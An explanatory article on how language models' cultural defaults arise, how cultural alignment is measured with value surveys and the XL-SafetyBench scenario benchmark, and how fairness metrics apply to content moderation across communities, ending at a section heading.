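# Cultural alignment and fairness in AI dialogue, education and content moderation

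## What does cultural alignment of a language model mean?

Cultural alignment is the degree to which a language model's answers and judgments fit the norms, values and knowledge of the people it serves. For example, a chatbot might recommend chrysanthemums to someone in Lyon who asks what to give a neighbour as a thank-you present. Nobody would object to this in many countries, but in France chrysanthemums signify death. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives this example and classes it as a failure of cultural safety, because the advice is harmless in general but wrong for the person who asked.

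A model can make similar mistakes when it explains a lesson or decides whether a post is abusive. The source of its assumptions about ordinary life helps explain why.

### Where the defaults come from

A language model is a program that predicts text. Its developers first train it on a very large amount of text, much of it from the web. The model predicts the next fragment of text, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct prediction more likely. This stage, called pre-training, gives the model grammar, facts and much information about how people behave. What the model learns roughly reflects what people wrote down and what the developers' filters kept, and Western sources dominate that text.

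Post-training is the later part of training, when the model learns to follow instructions. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to imitate sample answers. In preference optimisation, which follows, people or other models compare pairs of answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the preferred one. *Value Drifts* (2025) tracked the values that Llama-3 and Qwen-3 models expressed through both stages. Supervised fine-tuning generally set those values, and preference optimisation rarely changed them afterwards. If that holds more widely, whoever writes or selects the sample answers has a large influence on the values a model expresses.

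The nature of the resulting default is fairly well established. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) had four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, rate 150 everyday scenarios without naming a society. They compared these default ratings with each model's ratings for 90 named societies. The United States was the closest match for three models and the second closest for the fourth. When the default ratings were compared with survey responses instead, the United States ranked between 4th and 24th. The default therefore seems to reflect how the models represent American norms, which differs somewhat from what Americans report.

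One trained model can do many jobs. A company can write instructions that make it a chatbot, a school supplier can instruct it to tutor students and mark their work, and a platform can have it read and judge posts. The model keeps its defaults in each job unless somebody changes them.

### Knowledge, values and conduct

Anthropologists have defined culture in hundreds of ways. Many of these definitions go back to Edward Tylor's from 1871, which *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (AlKhamissi, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2024) summarises as covering knowledge, belief, art, morals, law, custom and habit. For language models, it is enough to define culture more narrowly as the norms, values, knowledge and ways of speaking that a group shares. A cultural norm is a shared expectation about proper conduct, such as how to refuse a gift or address an elder.

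Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs*, surveyed more than 90 papers on culture in language models and found none that explicitly defined culture. The definition was implicit in the test data. For example, a paper that tests what a model knows about food uses food as a proxy for culture. They sort these proxies into demographic proxies (whose culture is tested) and semantic proxies (which part of life is tested). *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (2026) warns that a test can appear cross-cultural while covering only a narrow part of culture, such as trivia or answers to a values questionnaire.

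The term "cultural alignment" is also used loosely. In *CultureMINE*, Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues (2026) sorted over 375 papers and identified nine distinct capabilities, including predicting survey answers, behaving in line with a culture's values, and knowing facts about it. For most purposes, distinguishing three senses is enough.

*Knowledge* is the simplest. A model has it if it can report which foods a kosher diet forbids, or which flowers the French take to a grave. Pawar, Park and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 300 papers for their *Survey of Cultural Awareness in Language Models* and found that most work aims to add this kind of knowledge to training data and tests. Models' knowledge remains patchy. When Eriksson and colleagues did name the society, all four models underestimated the differences between societies by more than half, compared with a survey of over 25,000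 people.

In many papers, cultural alignment proper means alignment of *values*. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) describes it as the degree to which a model's behaviour reflects a culture's common beliefs about what is desirable and proper. Researchers usually give the model survey questions and compare its answers with those of real respondents, often from the World Values Survey, which covers many countries. It is unclear whether a model has values in this sense. Khan and colleagues found that reversing the order of the answer options, or asking for a number instead of words, often changed a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries. Users may not want this kind of alignment either. Someone in Cairo, for example, may well want a model to understand common Egyptian views on divorce but not want it to voice them.

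*Conduct* means acting by a culture's norms when they are relevant, without a reminder. The person in Lyon, for example, did not ask about the symbolism of flowers. According to Pawar and colleagues, the model has to recognise the social context, decide whether culture matters for the request, and then interpret the request accordingly. Knowledge is only part of this, because having the relevant facts does not settle which of them apply. *NORMCRAFT* (2026) gives the example of a request for sunscreen advice, which in some places also raises expectations about suitable clothing.

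A model can also overdo cultural alignment. Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025), in *Culture is Not Trivia*, count both discernment and adaptation as parts of competence, since a system that adapts everywhere ends up stereotyping people. *Whose Norms?* (2026) reports that models hold to some norms, including symbolic norms about gifts, more strictly than people do.

A model can know a culture's customs and still fail to apply them when giving advice. At a birthday party in Indonesia, for example, the documented custom is for the host to put a wrapped present aside and open it later. *The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models, all much smaller than the leading commercial ones, on 9,261 scenarios like this one, built from a guide to customs in 75 countries. The models picked the documented behaviour 76% to 87% of the time when told the country and given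 two options, but recommended it only 58% to 75% of the time when asked for advice in their own words.

That gap probably overstates the problem. Random guessing gets half of the two-option questions right, so a model that had learned half the customs and guessed the rest would score 75%, and a simple correction for guessing removes most of the difference. A further experiment shows more convincingly that models can have learned a custom and still not apply it in their answers. The researchers added a false claim to the prompt (for the party, that people open gifts immediately), and the share of free advice that fit the real custom fell to between 16% and 43%. In two of the models, they then blocked internal access to the false sentence while the model wrote its answer. The share rose to 58% in one and 67% in the other, within two points of each model's result on the same scenarios without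 the false claim.

The same failure can happen in a more ordinary way, when the user doesn't name the country. Arif and colleagues found that the models' advice then fit the norms of five English-speaking countries 22 to 26 percentage points more often than those of the other countries. Naming the country reduced this gap to 7 to 9 points. A host in Jakarta who doesn't mention Jakarta is therefore more likely to get Anglophone etiquette, even from a model that could have described the Indonesian custom. A stranger given the same question wouldn't know where the party was either, but might ask.

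### Language, country and culture

The language of a request is a weak clue to the user's culture. *DaKultur*, a study of Danish by Müller-Eberstein, Zhang and van der Goot (2025), starts from the observation that models able to converse in languages other than English still give anglocentric or inappropriate answers in them. Many languages are also used in many cultures. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) gives the example of a medical question in Spanish, which might come from a doctor in Madrid, a health worker in rural Oaxaca or a patient in Buenos Aires. These users differ in their beliefs about health, their clinical norms and the resources available to them.

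Some studies assume that a language stands for its dominant culture. AlKhamissi and colleagues state this assumption openly, but concede that French writing from France gets far more attention than French writing from Senegal. Eriksson and colleagues could check whether the assumption hides differences between countries that share a language, because people in Algeria and Saudi Arabia had answered the same Arabic questionnaire. The two populations gave different answers, but none of the four models reproduced the difference, whether prompted in English or Arabic.

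Country is a more specific label, but it also has problems. National borders are political, and *Hire Your Anthropologist!* (2025) argues that treating them as cultural boundaries ignores differences among the people inside them and overlooks diasporas. One test it criticises puts Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under a single label. Caste matters a great deal in India but receives little attention in this research, which Adilazuarda and colleagues attribute to the use of categories from Western debates about diversity. They also point out that everyone belongs to several cultures at once, by region, religion, class and profession, and that the situation determines which one matters. Knowing that a woman lives in Canada does little to help a model advise her on a family funeral if she grew up in Manila and is raising children in Toronto with a Portuguese husband.

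Survey researchers disagree about how much the country label misses. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, cite scholars who find that values vary far more within countries than between them, and others who defend the nation as a powerful cultural unit. They compared the answers of ten commercial models with those of 50,116 people in the European Social Survey, which covered 29 European countries and Israel, to find what predicts how closely a person's values match a model's. Country alone explained about as much as 15 social and demographic characteristics together, including education, income and religion, and combining the two explained substantially more than either. At least in Europe, the country label looks usable but leaves out a lot.

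Researchers keep using country as a proxy for culture mainly because the data are organized by country. Surveys sample country by country and etiquette guides have a page per country, so a study that uses either can cover dozens of groups with modest resources. Researchers keep using language for a similar reason. Every prompt is in some language, but the user's region, religion or family history is usually missing. Of the 90 papers that Adilazuarda and colleagues classified, 37 used region as a proxy and 35 used language, with 17 using both. Zhou and colleagues read the limitations stated in 57 papers, and 28% of the papers listed a proxy too coarse to capture variation within a group. A finding about "Indonesian norms" is best read as a finding about documented or average norms in Indonesia, which a particular Indonesian may not share.

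### What conversation, education and moderation require

The cultural alignment a system needs depends on its task. Pawar and colleagues contrast mathematical reasoning, which does not depend on culture, with hate speech detection, which does, because norms about what counts as hateful vary.

Conversation mostly requires tact. In one scenario from Arif and colleagues, a coworker in Thailand has just presented a plan full of errors. People there generally avoid direct criticism, so good advice is to raise the errors indirectly. Tact also involves recognizing what a user has left unsaid. Pawar and colleagues describe the Japanese practice of *haragei* ("belly talk"), in which people rely on unspoken understandings. A model that takes every sentence literally will misread users who communicate this way. Chatbot users can at least correct the model or stop using it, and earlier studies cited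 by Adilazuarda and colleagues found that people from some cultures did eventually abandon systems that lacked cultural awareness.

In education, a culturally aligned model should give pupils relevant material and judge their work fairly. A word problem about restaurant tips is harder for a child who has never seen anyone leave a tip, even though the arithmetic is the same. Marking matters more, because a pupil who organises an essay the way her school taught her may lose marks if the model applies the conventions of another school system. She would find this hard to notice because she is still learning what a good essay looks like.

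A moderation system has to work out what a post means to the people who will read it and whether it is offensive, because the same word can be a slur in one community and a joke among friends in another. When the system gets this wrong, it may take down content that the rules allow (over-removal) or leave up content that they forbid (under-removal). People usually have no chance to explain their posts before the decision and, as Wightman and colleagues note, may not know that a language model was involved.

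## How is cultural alignment measured, and does it predict behaviour in use?

Researchers usually measure cultural alignment as the distance between a model's survey answers and a population's. This method has produced one fairly solid result, that models lean towards Western values, and many finer claims that depend on how the researchers phrased the questions. The evidence suggests that the scores do not predict well how a model treats someone who asks it for help.

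### From ten answers to a distance

In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) developed a widely cited version of the method, which they later extended to models released up to May 2024. Their version uses ten items from the Integrated Values Surveys, which combine the World Values Survey with a similar European one. Eight are single questions on happiness, trust in people, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, homosexuality, abortion and national pride. The other two are short indices of post-materialist values and personal autonomy.

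The prompt tells the model that it is an average human being answering a survey and asks for only a number or an option. The researchers repeat each question with ten descriptions of the respondent, such as "a typical person" or "a world citizen". They standardize each answer by subtracting the average human answer and dividing by the standard deviation.

Next, they combine the ten answers into two weighted sums. The weights come from a principal component analysis of the human data, a technique that finds the few weighted sums that preserve the most variation. One sum runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as tolerance of foreigners and of different sexual orientations. The other runs from traditional to secular values. A fixed rescaling turns the sums into coordinates on the Inglehart-Welzel cultural map, a standard chart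 of the world's societies:

x = 1.81 × (first sum) + 0.38

y = 1.61 × (second sum) − 0.01

Each country also has a point on the map, the average of its respondents. The misalignment is the straight-line distance between the model at (x₁, y₁) and the country at (x₂, y₂):

d = √((x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)²)

For example, *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) reran the procedure and placed GPT-4o at (3.66, 0.18). An invented country at (0.66, −1.07) would differ from it by 3.00 and 1.25 on the two coordinates, so the distance would be √(9.00 + 1.56) = 3.25. If an instruction to answer as someone from that country moved the model to (1.26, −0.27), the differences would shrink to 0.60 and 0.80, and the distance to 1.00.

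Tao and colleagues compared five GPT models with 107 countries and territories. All five were closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o was closest to Finland, at a distance of 0.20, and farthest from Jordan, at 4.10. When cultural prompting told GPT-4o that it was born and lived in a particular country, its average distance fell from 2.42 to 1.57, and its distance from Jordan fell to 0.36. For 29% of the countries, the prompt left the distance unchanged or increased it. Finland was one of these, as GPT-4o moved 2.43 units away from it when told to be Finnish.

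*Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) largely follows the procedure for open-weight models. The map's two axes preserve only 39% of the variation in people's answers, so two respondents at the same point can disagree about many things.

Raw distance can also flatter a model. Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, used a different questionnaire, Geert Hofstede's Values Survey Module, which scores 24 questions on six dimensions such as individualism. They told ten models, five American and five Chinese, to answer as an average person from each of 20 countries. The answers bunched near the middle of the scales whatever the country. India came out as the best-aligned country on raw distance, simply because real Indian scores lie close to the average across countries. The researchers therefore proposed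 a ratio:

deviation ratio = (country's distance from the average country) / (model's distance from the country)

A model that always gave the average country's answers would score about 1 for every country. The models scored 1.99 for the United States, between 1.02 and 1.13 for Germany, Japan, India and Spain, and below 1 for the other 15 countries, down to 0.59 for Bangladesh. For those 15, the average country's answers would have been closer to the real population's than the models' role-played answers were.

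### Does the language matter?

If a model absorbed its values from text, a prompt in Arabic might produce answers closer to those of Egyptians than a prompt in English. AlKhamissi and colleagues tested this by simulating individual respondents. They took 303 profiles of Egyptians from the World Values Survey and matched each with an American of the same sex, age, social class, education and marital status. Four models received each profile and answered 30 questions in both languages.

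The researchers scored the answers in two ways. The hard score is the share of answers identical to the real person's. The soft score gives partial credit on questions with ordered options:

soft score = 1 − |model's answer − person's answer| / (number of options − 1)

On a five-point scale, a model that answers 2 for a person who answered 4 scores 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. The researchers left out questions on which the matched Egyptian and American gave the same answer, because these can't show which of the two the model resembles.

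Using Arabic instead of English helped somewhat. GPT-3.5's soft score for the Egyptians rose from 47.1% to 50.2%, and AceGPT, a model tuned on Arabic, gained about as much. Llama 2, trained mainly on English, did worse in Arabic (44.7% against 48.0%). Averaged across languages and all four models, which are now old, the soft score was 59.1% for the Americans and 47.2% for the Egyptians. Switching to Arabic therefore added about three points at most, while the gap between the Americans and the Egyptians was about twelve.

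Prompt language can also change advice. In *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses*, models judged depression to be more severe and more often recommended that a friend see a therapist when given the same information in English rather than Chinese. Earlier research had found a similar pattern in people.

*Multilingual != Multicultural* (Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale, 2025) tests whether a model that gets better at a language also fits its speakers' values better, using Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese. The researchers prompted models in each language to imagine surveying random people on a topic, because when models are asked for their own view, their answers tend to follow whatever the question suggests. GPT-3.5 then labelled each imagined reply as for or against. The researchers compared the share in favour on each topic with the real share in the World Values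 Survey. Their alignment score is the rank correlation between the two. A score of 1 would mean that the model orders the topics from least to most popular exactly as the population does.

In Google's Gemma family, models with better language ability had better cultural alignment in all four languages. In OpenAI's models, the relation was positive in English, indistinguishable from zero in Danish and Portuguese, and negative in Dutch. The published version of the study adds a third family, OLMo, whose results Rystrøm and colleagues also found inconsistent. The Gemma and OpenAI trends rest on only three models each, so the negative result for Dutch is weak evidence. But the study gives no reason to expect that greater fluency will lead to alignment with local values. Five of the six Gemma and OpenAI models fitted American values better than local ones in Dutch, three did in Danish, and none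 did in Portuguese.

The strongest predictor of alignment was whether a model took the same stance when asked again. Resampled human survey answers correlated with each other at 0.66 to 0.84, and the models were less consistent than that in every language. The best alignment scores were only around 0.4. Inconsistent answers lower any correlation, so some of that shortfall probably reflects inconsistency more than wrong values.

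### How much depends on the wording?

Khan and colleagues identified three assumptions behind the survey method and tested each on five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

*Stability* is the assumption that alignment belongs to the model and doesn't depend on how the test is designed. The effect of reordering answer options, described earlier, is evidence against it. The researchers also looked for preferences that a model reveals without being asked about values. GPT-4o rewrote 600 job application letters in opposing styles, for example one individualist and one collectivist, and the models then rated the letters as if hiring. Asking for reasons before the rating significantly changed the models' preferences on three of Hofstede's six dimensions. So did changing the model's role from hiring manager to job applicant or career coach. Switching between four-,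 five- and six-point scales made a significant but mostly small difference on five dimensions. But preferences about hierarchy hardly changed in any of these tests.

*Extrapolability* means that alignment with a culture on a few issues predicts alignment on others. The researchers grouped 65 countries by their scores on all six dimensions, then regrouped them using only some of them. With one or two dimensions, the new groups matched the original ones little better than chance. The same was true of the human data, so the problem applies to short questionnaires in general, not only to those given to models.

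*Steerability* means that a prompt can make a model answer like people from a chosen country. Khan and colleagues compared models' answers to 180 questions with those of 15 countries. The average distance between a model and a country was 6.1 times the average distance between two countries. With prompts optimised on half of the questions, the ratio was still 1.9. A person from another country would usually have represented a country better than the model did. The ratio may exaggerate the failure, since national averages tend to lie closer together than single answers. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that even where steering works, as it did for Jordan on the cultural map, the answers may reflect compliance with the prompt rather than stable values.

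In one example, whether GPT-4o ranked lives by country depended on whether it was offered a neutral option. Mazeika and colleagues reported that the model valued lives in some countries above lives in others. Khan and colleagues later also found a ranking when they made it choose between lives from 11 countries on a four-point scale with no midpoint. When they added a midpoint that meant "no preference", GPT-4o chose it every time.

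Nguyen and Ahmad examined the cultural map itself in the same spirit. They put its ten items to 12 models and calculated a noise-to-signal ratio for each model on each question:

ratio = (spread across repeated runs + spread across rewordings) / (spread between models)

The ratio exceeded 1 for 49 of 117 valid pairs, meaning that a model's answers varied more with chance and wording than the models differed from one another. GPT-4o's ratio exceeded 1 on six of the ten questions. Making the prompt friendlier or more combative moved one model, Mistral-7B, by 2.4 units on the map, about the same as the distance between GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the worked example above, a shift that large could change a distance of 3.25 to anything from 0.84 to 5.66. Other models barely moved, and one Qwen model shifted by at most 0.11.

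Refusals also make alignment harder to measure. Llama 3.1 never answered the questions on homosexuality and abortion, and AceGPT never answered the one on national pride, so neither model could be placed on the map. These questions distinguish cultures especially well, but safety training makes models more likely to avoid them.

The general finding that models lean Western holds despite these criticisms. All ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place on the map fell on the self-expression side, including four developed in China. Sukiennik et al. and AlKhamissi et al. used different questions and scoring and found the closest fit with Americans. The noise ratio doesn't undermine this finding, because its denominator is the spread between models, and a question that can't distinguish two models can still show that both are far from Jordan. The cause is less certain. The usual explanation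 is Western training data, but Nguyen and Ahmad tested every model in English, which may also make the answers more Western.

The exact coordinates, and most rankings of one model against another, are much weaker evidence. If a remedy moves a model half a unit closer to a country, that means little when a change of tone could have moved it two units. Khan and colleagues accept that the assumptions behind surveys may hold in narrow cases, and they recommend that researchers register their experiments in advance and try to disprove their own results.

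### Noticing a custom in an ordinary request

Even a stable survey score only compares a model's answers with people's answers. Tao and colleagues warn against assuming that models' responses to value surveys correlate with their behaviour, as people's do. Likewise, to find out whether tuning a model on survey answers helps with a task such as moderation, researchers need to test it on that task.

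The Cultural Benchmark in XL-SafetyBench, released in May 2026, comes closer to real use. Choi and colleagues covered ten countries with one language each: the United States, France, Germany, Spain, South Korea, Japan, India (in Hindi), Indonesia, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Each country has 100 scenarios, each containing one cultural sensitivity within a larger task. For example, throwing bread away is disrespectful in Türkiye, so a user asks for help with something else and mentions in passing a plan to throw some out. The model succeeds if its reply shows that it detected the sensitivity.

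A model with web search proposed sensitivities in six areas: symbolic taboos and gifts, food and hospitality, death and mourning, daily conduct, hierarchy and forms of address, and law. Two native speakers per country, who had each lived there for at least 15 years, narrowed these down to 20. Claude Opus 4.6 then wrote scenarios, a second model screened them, and the native speakers chose five for each sensitivity. The two annotators worked separately, and a candidate was dropped if either judged it invalid. They agreed on more than 92% of these yes-or-no judgements, but only moderately on how offensive a violation would be (a weighted kappa of 0.50, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

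The main measure is the Cultural Sensitivity Rate:

CSR = 100 × (relevant replies that show awareness) / (relevant replies)

If 98 of 100 replies address the scenario and 49 of those raise the problem, the CSR is 50%. Excluding irrelevant replies separates cultural failures from failures to understand the request. The exclusion made almost no difference for the ten large international models, which nearly always gave relevant replies.

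Choi and colleagues also gave the models 200 short messages in which the same violation was the main subject. On average, the models recognised the problem in 83.2% of these messages but only 49.9% of the longer scenarios, and all ten did worse on the scenarios.

| Model | Direct (%) | Embedded (%) | Embedded, US (%) | Embedded, India (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.5 | 76.1 | 90 | 63 |
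| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.9 | 72.7 | 87 | 58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.4 | 68.2 | 87 | 48 |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.9 | 64.4 | 85 | 63 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93.0 | 63.6 | 79 | 47 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 87.9 | 60.4 | 84 | 41 |
| GPT-5-mini | 82.3 | 42.8 | 70 | 33 |
| Grok 4.20 | 83.9 | 25.4 | 56 | 14 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 69.8 | 13.8 | 32 | 6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 58.8 | 11.5 | 25 | 4 |

GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 were about equally good at recognising a violation when it was the subject of the message, but GPT-5.4 detected more than twice as many in the scenarios. A test of direct recognition would not have shown that difference. Guessing can't explain the gap, although it could with the two-option questions that Arif and colleagues used. But the scenarios are longer and framed differently, so distraction may account for some of it.

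The country averages ranged from 69.5% for the United States to 37.7% for India, with Türkiye at 38.5%. The order in between doesn't follow the Western lean of the surveys, since South Korea (59.8%) and Indonesia (52.9%) scored higher than Germany (51.6%), Spain (47.2%) and France (46.1%). Nine of the ten countries also appear in Sukiennik and colleagues' ranking of value alignment. The United States leads both lists, but the rank correlation among the other eight is close to zero. The comparison is rough, because the models differ and one country's scenarios may be harder than another's. Still, it doesn't support using a survey score to predict whether a model will notice a local custom.

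The models scored lowest on symbolic taboos and gifts, with an average of 31.5%, and highest on legal matters (56.3%). Legal matters include blasphemy and insults to royalty, where local law can conflict with free expression. Choi and colleagues suggest that models learn laws and official forms of address more easily because these appear in many documents.

Switching to English made no difference on average across seven of the countries (47.5% either way). The local language worked slightly better for the three European countries, and English slightly better for Türkiye, South Korea, India and Japan. General ability explained little of the variation between countries. Scores on Global-MMLU, a multilingual exam-style test, correlated with the CSR at 0.84 across models and languages, but the correlation fell to 0.23 after the researchers removed each model's and each language's average. This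 fits what Rystrøm and colleagues found for values.

Models built for a particular country did much worse, so training on a local language evidently doesn't enable a model to identify local problems. Choi and colleagues tested 27 of these models on their own countries, and 25 scored below 15%, including several that scored zero. The best, South Korea's EXAONE-236B, scored 30%, half the average of the international models on the same scenarios. Size partly explains the low scores, since models with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) averaged 1.1% and those with more than 50 billion averaged 13.8%. But Japan's Rakuten AI 3.0 has 671 billion parameters and scored only 13%.

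XL-SafetyBench also measures resistance to deliberate misuse. Among the seven closed-weight models, this resistance was not reliably related to cultural awareness, and Choi and colleagues recommend reporting the two separately. A single safety score could hide the fact that a model refuses to help criminals but still gives offensive advice about a funeral.

The benchmark has several limits. With one language per country, it can't separate the effect of Hindi from the effect of India. Every scenario is a single text message, whereas a real user might mention the custom later or correct the model. GPT-5.2 judged the replies and agreed with human annotators on 87.6% of a sample from seven countries. The sample left out France, Indonesia and Türkiye. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the scenarios and was also one of the models tested. Every scenario contains a sensitivity, so the CSR doesn't penalise false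 alarms, and a model that constantly lectures users about customs could do well. All ten international models date from spring 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may score higher.

### Translated and locally written tests

Translating an English test is a cheaper way to test a model in Turkish, but the translation won't include questions about bread because nobody had reason to put them in the original. *Culturally-Adapted Red-Teaming Across East and Southeast Asian Contexts* (Choi, Lim and Kim, 2026) found that translated safety tests understated the risk in 44 of 48 combinations of language and type of harm, in a comparison covering Korean, Japanese, Thai and Khmer.

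Mustafa and Wu (2026), in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, reviewed 37 benchmarks, 27 on safety and 10 on general ability. Eight consist entirely of text by native speakers, two entirely of text translated from English, and two entirely of machine-generated text. The other 25 mix these sources. Although few benchmarks are purely translated, Mustafa and Wu count reliance on translated English prompts among the field's recurring habits.

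Languages with little digital text or labelled data get the least attention in safety work. Seven of the 27 safety benchmarks focus on such languages, compared with nine of the 10 general-ability benchmarks. One general-ability benchmark, BharatBench, uses linguists across 22 Indian languages. No safety benchmark for those languages has involved linguists on that scale.

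## When is a cultural mismatch unfair?

The international models tested on XL-SafetyBench detected local sensitivities far less often in Indian scenarios than in American ones. Whether that difference is unfair depends on what harm the missed problems cause Indian users and whether the same people keep facing such harm elsewhere.

*Relative notions of fairness*, a chapter of an online textbook on fairness in machine learning, defines discrimination as different treatment that systematically puts one social group at a disadvantage. Different treatment can't be wrong in itself, because many machine learning systems exist to treat people differently. If a single employer rejected left-handed applicants, people might merely find that irrational, but handedness would deserve special concern if left-handed people lost opportunities in every area of life.

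Cultural mismatches can build up when one model, with the same defaults, does many jobs. A teenager in Lagos could get odd advice from a chatbot, a low mark from a tutoring program and a warning from a social network, all because of the same training.

### What a mismatch can cost

A service gap exists when the same system works better for some groups than for others. One bad answer may do little damage, but users who often get bad answers have to explain where they live, check the advice or do without the system.

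Representational harm occurs when a system stereotypes, demeans or omits a group. Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) argue in *Language (Technology) is Power* that this is harmful in its own right, even if nobody loses a job as a result. Beliefs about a way of speaking often turn into beliefs about its speakers, which help maintain social hierarchies. Blodgett and colleagues also count differences in performance as representational harm, but treating these separately is useful here because a model can serve people badly without demeaning them.

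A person can also lose a benefit or a right, such as a mark, an account or a post. Researchers call the unfair distribution of resources and opportunities *allocational harm*. Blodgett and colleagues surveyed 146 papers on bias in language technology and found that 30 gave allocational harm as a motivation, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it.

One mistake can do all three kinds of damage. If a program marks down essays for features of Nigerian English, it works less well for Nigerian pupils, implies that their English is inferior and lowers their grades. The textbook chapter offers several accounts of why such treatment is wrong, including that the features may be irrelevant to what the essay is supposed to test and that the penalty may add to disadvantages the pupils already have. Discrimination can also be wrong when people are able to change the trait it targets. People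 can change their religion, for example, but religious discrimination is wrong because it expresses prejudice or disrespect. It's therefore a weak defence that the pupils could learn to write differently.

The cost of fixing a mismatch is a better defence. In *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, submitted to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, Barocas and Selbst (2015) noted that employers may need more data to assess members of marginalised groups accurately, but left open whether the extra expense could justify assessing them less well. The same question arises for any culture with few speakers or little text online. Cost seems a reasonable excuse for patchy advice about gifts, but a poor one for wrong marks, because a school can choose not to use the program on pupils whose work it can't mark accurately.

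### Error rates by group

Fairness researchers usually compare how often a system makes mistakes for different groups. In moderation, over-removals are the false positives and under-removals the false negatives. For a group *g*, the two error rates are:

FPR(g) = (acceptable posts removed) / (all acceptable posts), among posts linked to g

FNR(g) = (hateful posts left up) / (all hateful posts), among posts linked to g

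A post can be linked to a group through its author or its target. Wrongly removing posts mostly hurts the people who wrote them, so it makes sense to compare false positive rates by author. For false negatives, the target's group matters more, because leaving up harmful posts mostly hurts the people they attack.

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) introduced a widely used criterion called *equalized odds*. It requires both rates to be the same in every group:

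Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = y) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = b, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1

Here Ŷ is the system's decision (1 for removal), Y is the correct label and A is the group. Real systems rarely meet the criterion exactly, so researchers report the size of the gap. *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (2026), which deals with face images, uses the highest rate minus the lowest:

ΔFPR = max FPR(g) − min FPR(g)

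ΔFNR = max FNR(g) − min FNR(g)

If three groups have false positive rates of 2%, 3% and 9%, the gap is seven percentage points.

Another option is to report the accuracy for the worst-served group, which an average can hide. In one experiment in *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025), a model with ordinary training had an average accuracy of 55% but only 8% for its worst group. An established method that trains for the worst group raised that group's accuracy to 56% and the average to 70%.

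Sagawa and Hashimoto (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, describe this kind of training. Ordinary training minimises the average error, whereas theirs minimises the largest error among groups chosen in advance:

minimise over models: max over groups g of (average training error in g)

On its own, this fails for very large networks because they can fit every training example perfectly, which leaves no worst group to improve. When the researchers also limited how closely the network could fit its training data, accuracy for the worst group rose by 10 to 40 percentage points on three tasks.

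All of these measures need a correct label for each example. *FairBalance* (2021) warns that equalized odds can mislead when the labels are biased. A system that always reproduces the labels satisfies equalized odds. The paper that introduced the criterion counts this as an advantage, but it holds no matter who supplied the labels.

Barocas and Selbst made a similar point about hiring software, which learns from past judgements of who was a good employee and has to treat those judgements as true. If managers underrated disabled workers, their judgements were wrong about how well those people did their jobs, which is a matter of fact. But when one community finds a joke hateful and another finds it harmless, there may be no such fact to settle which judgement is right.

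### Two communities, one set of posts

An invented example shows how disagreement between communities affects the measures. Two communities read the same 1,000 posts. Community A finds 100 hateful and community B finds 160, including 80 posts that both find hateful.

| | A: hateful | A: acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| B: hateful | 80 | 80 | 160 |
| B: acceptable | 20 | 820 | 840 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

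A system that copies A's labels makes no errors by A's standard, but by B's standard it misses 80 of the 160 hateful posts (50%) and wrongly removes 20 of the 840 acceptable ones (2.4%). It is still 90% accurate by B's standard, because most posts are acceptable to everyone, so a developer who looked only at accuracy might see little wrong.

The platform could follow other rules:

| The system removes what is hateful to | Missed, by A's standard | Wrongly removed, by A's standard | Missed, by B's standard | Wrongly removed, by B's standard |
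|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 0% | 50% | 2.4% |
| B | 20% | 8.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Both A and B | 20% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Either A or B | 0% | 8.9% | 0% | 2.4% |

The communities disagree about 100 posts, and any decision on one of them is an error by somebody's standard. As long as everyone sees the same posts, a better model can't reduce the number of these errors. It can only change who bears them and whether they are hateful posts left up or acceptable posts taken down.

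In practice, developers often collect several labels for each post and keep the majority label. Suppose that 80% of the annotators come from A and 20% from B, that each post goes to five of them at random, and that everyone votes by their own community's standard. A post that only B finds hateful is labeled hateful only if at least three of its five annotators come from B. The chance of that is 5.8%, so about 5 of the 80 posts get the label, even though B supplies 20% of the annotators. If B supplied 40% of the annotators, still only 32% of these posts would get the label.

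*Venire* (2024), which presents a review system for community moderators, cites research for the general point that majority votes can reinforce the views of dominant groups. The few posts on which B prevails also look like labelling mistakes, so a developer may well remove them.

Averaging the votes instead keeps more information. With the same annotators, posts that only B finds hateful would score about 0.2, and posts that only A finds hateful about 0.8. If the system removes everything above 0.5, it again applies A's standard. If the threshold is 0.1, it removes whatever either community finds hateful. Whoever sets the threshold is therefore deciding whose standards apply, although it may look like a technical setting.

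### Three views of what fairness requires

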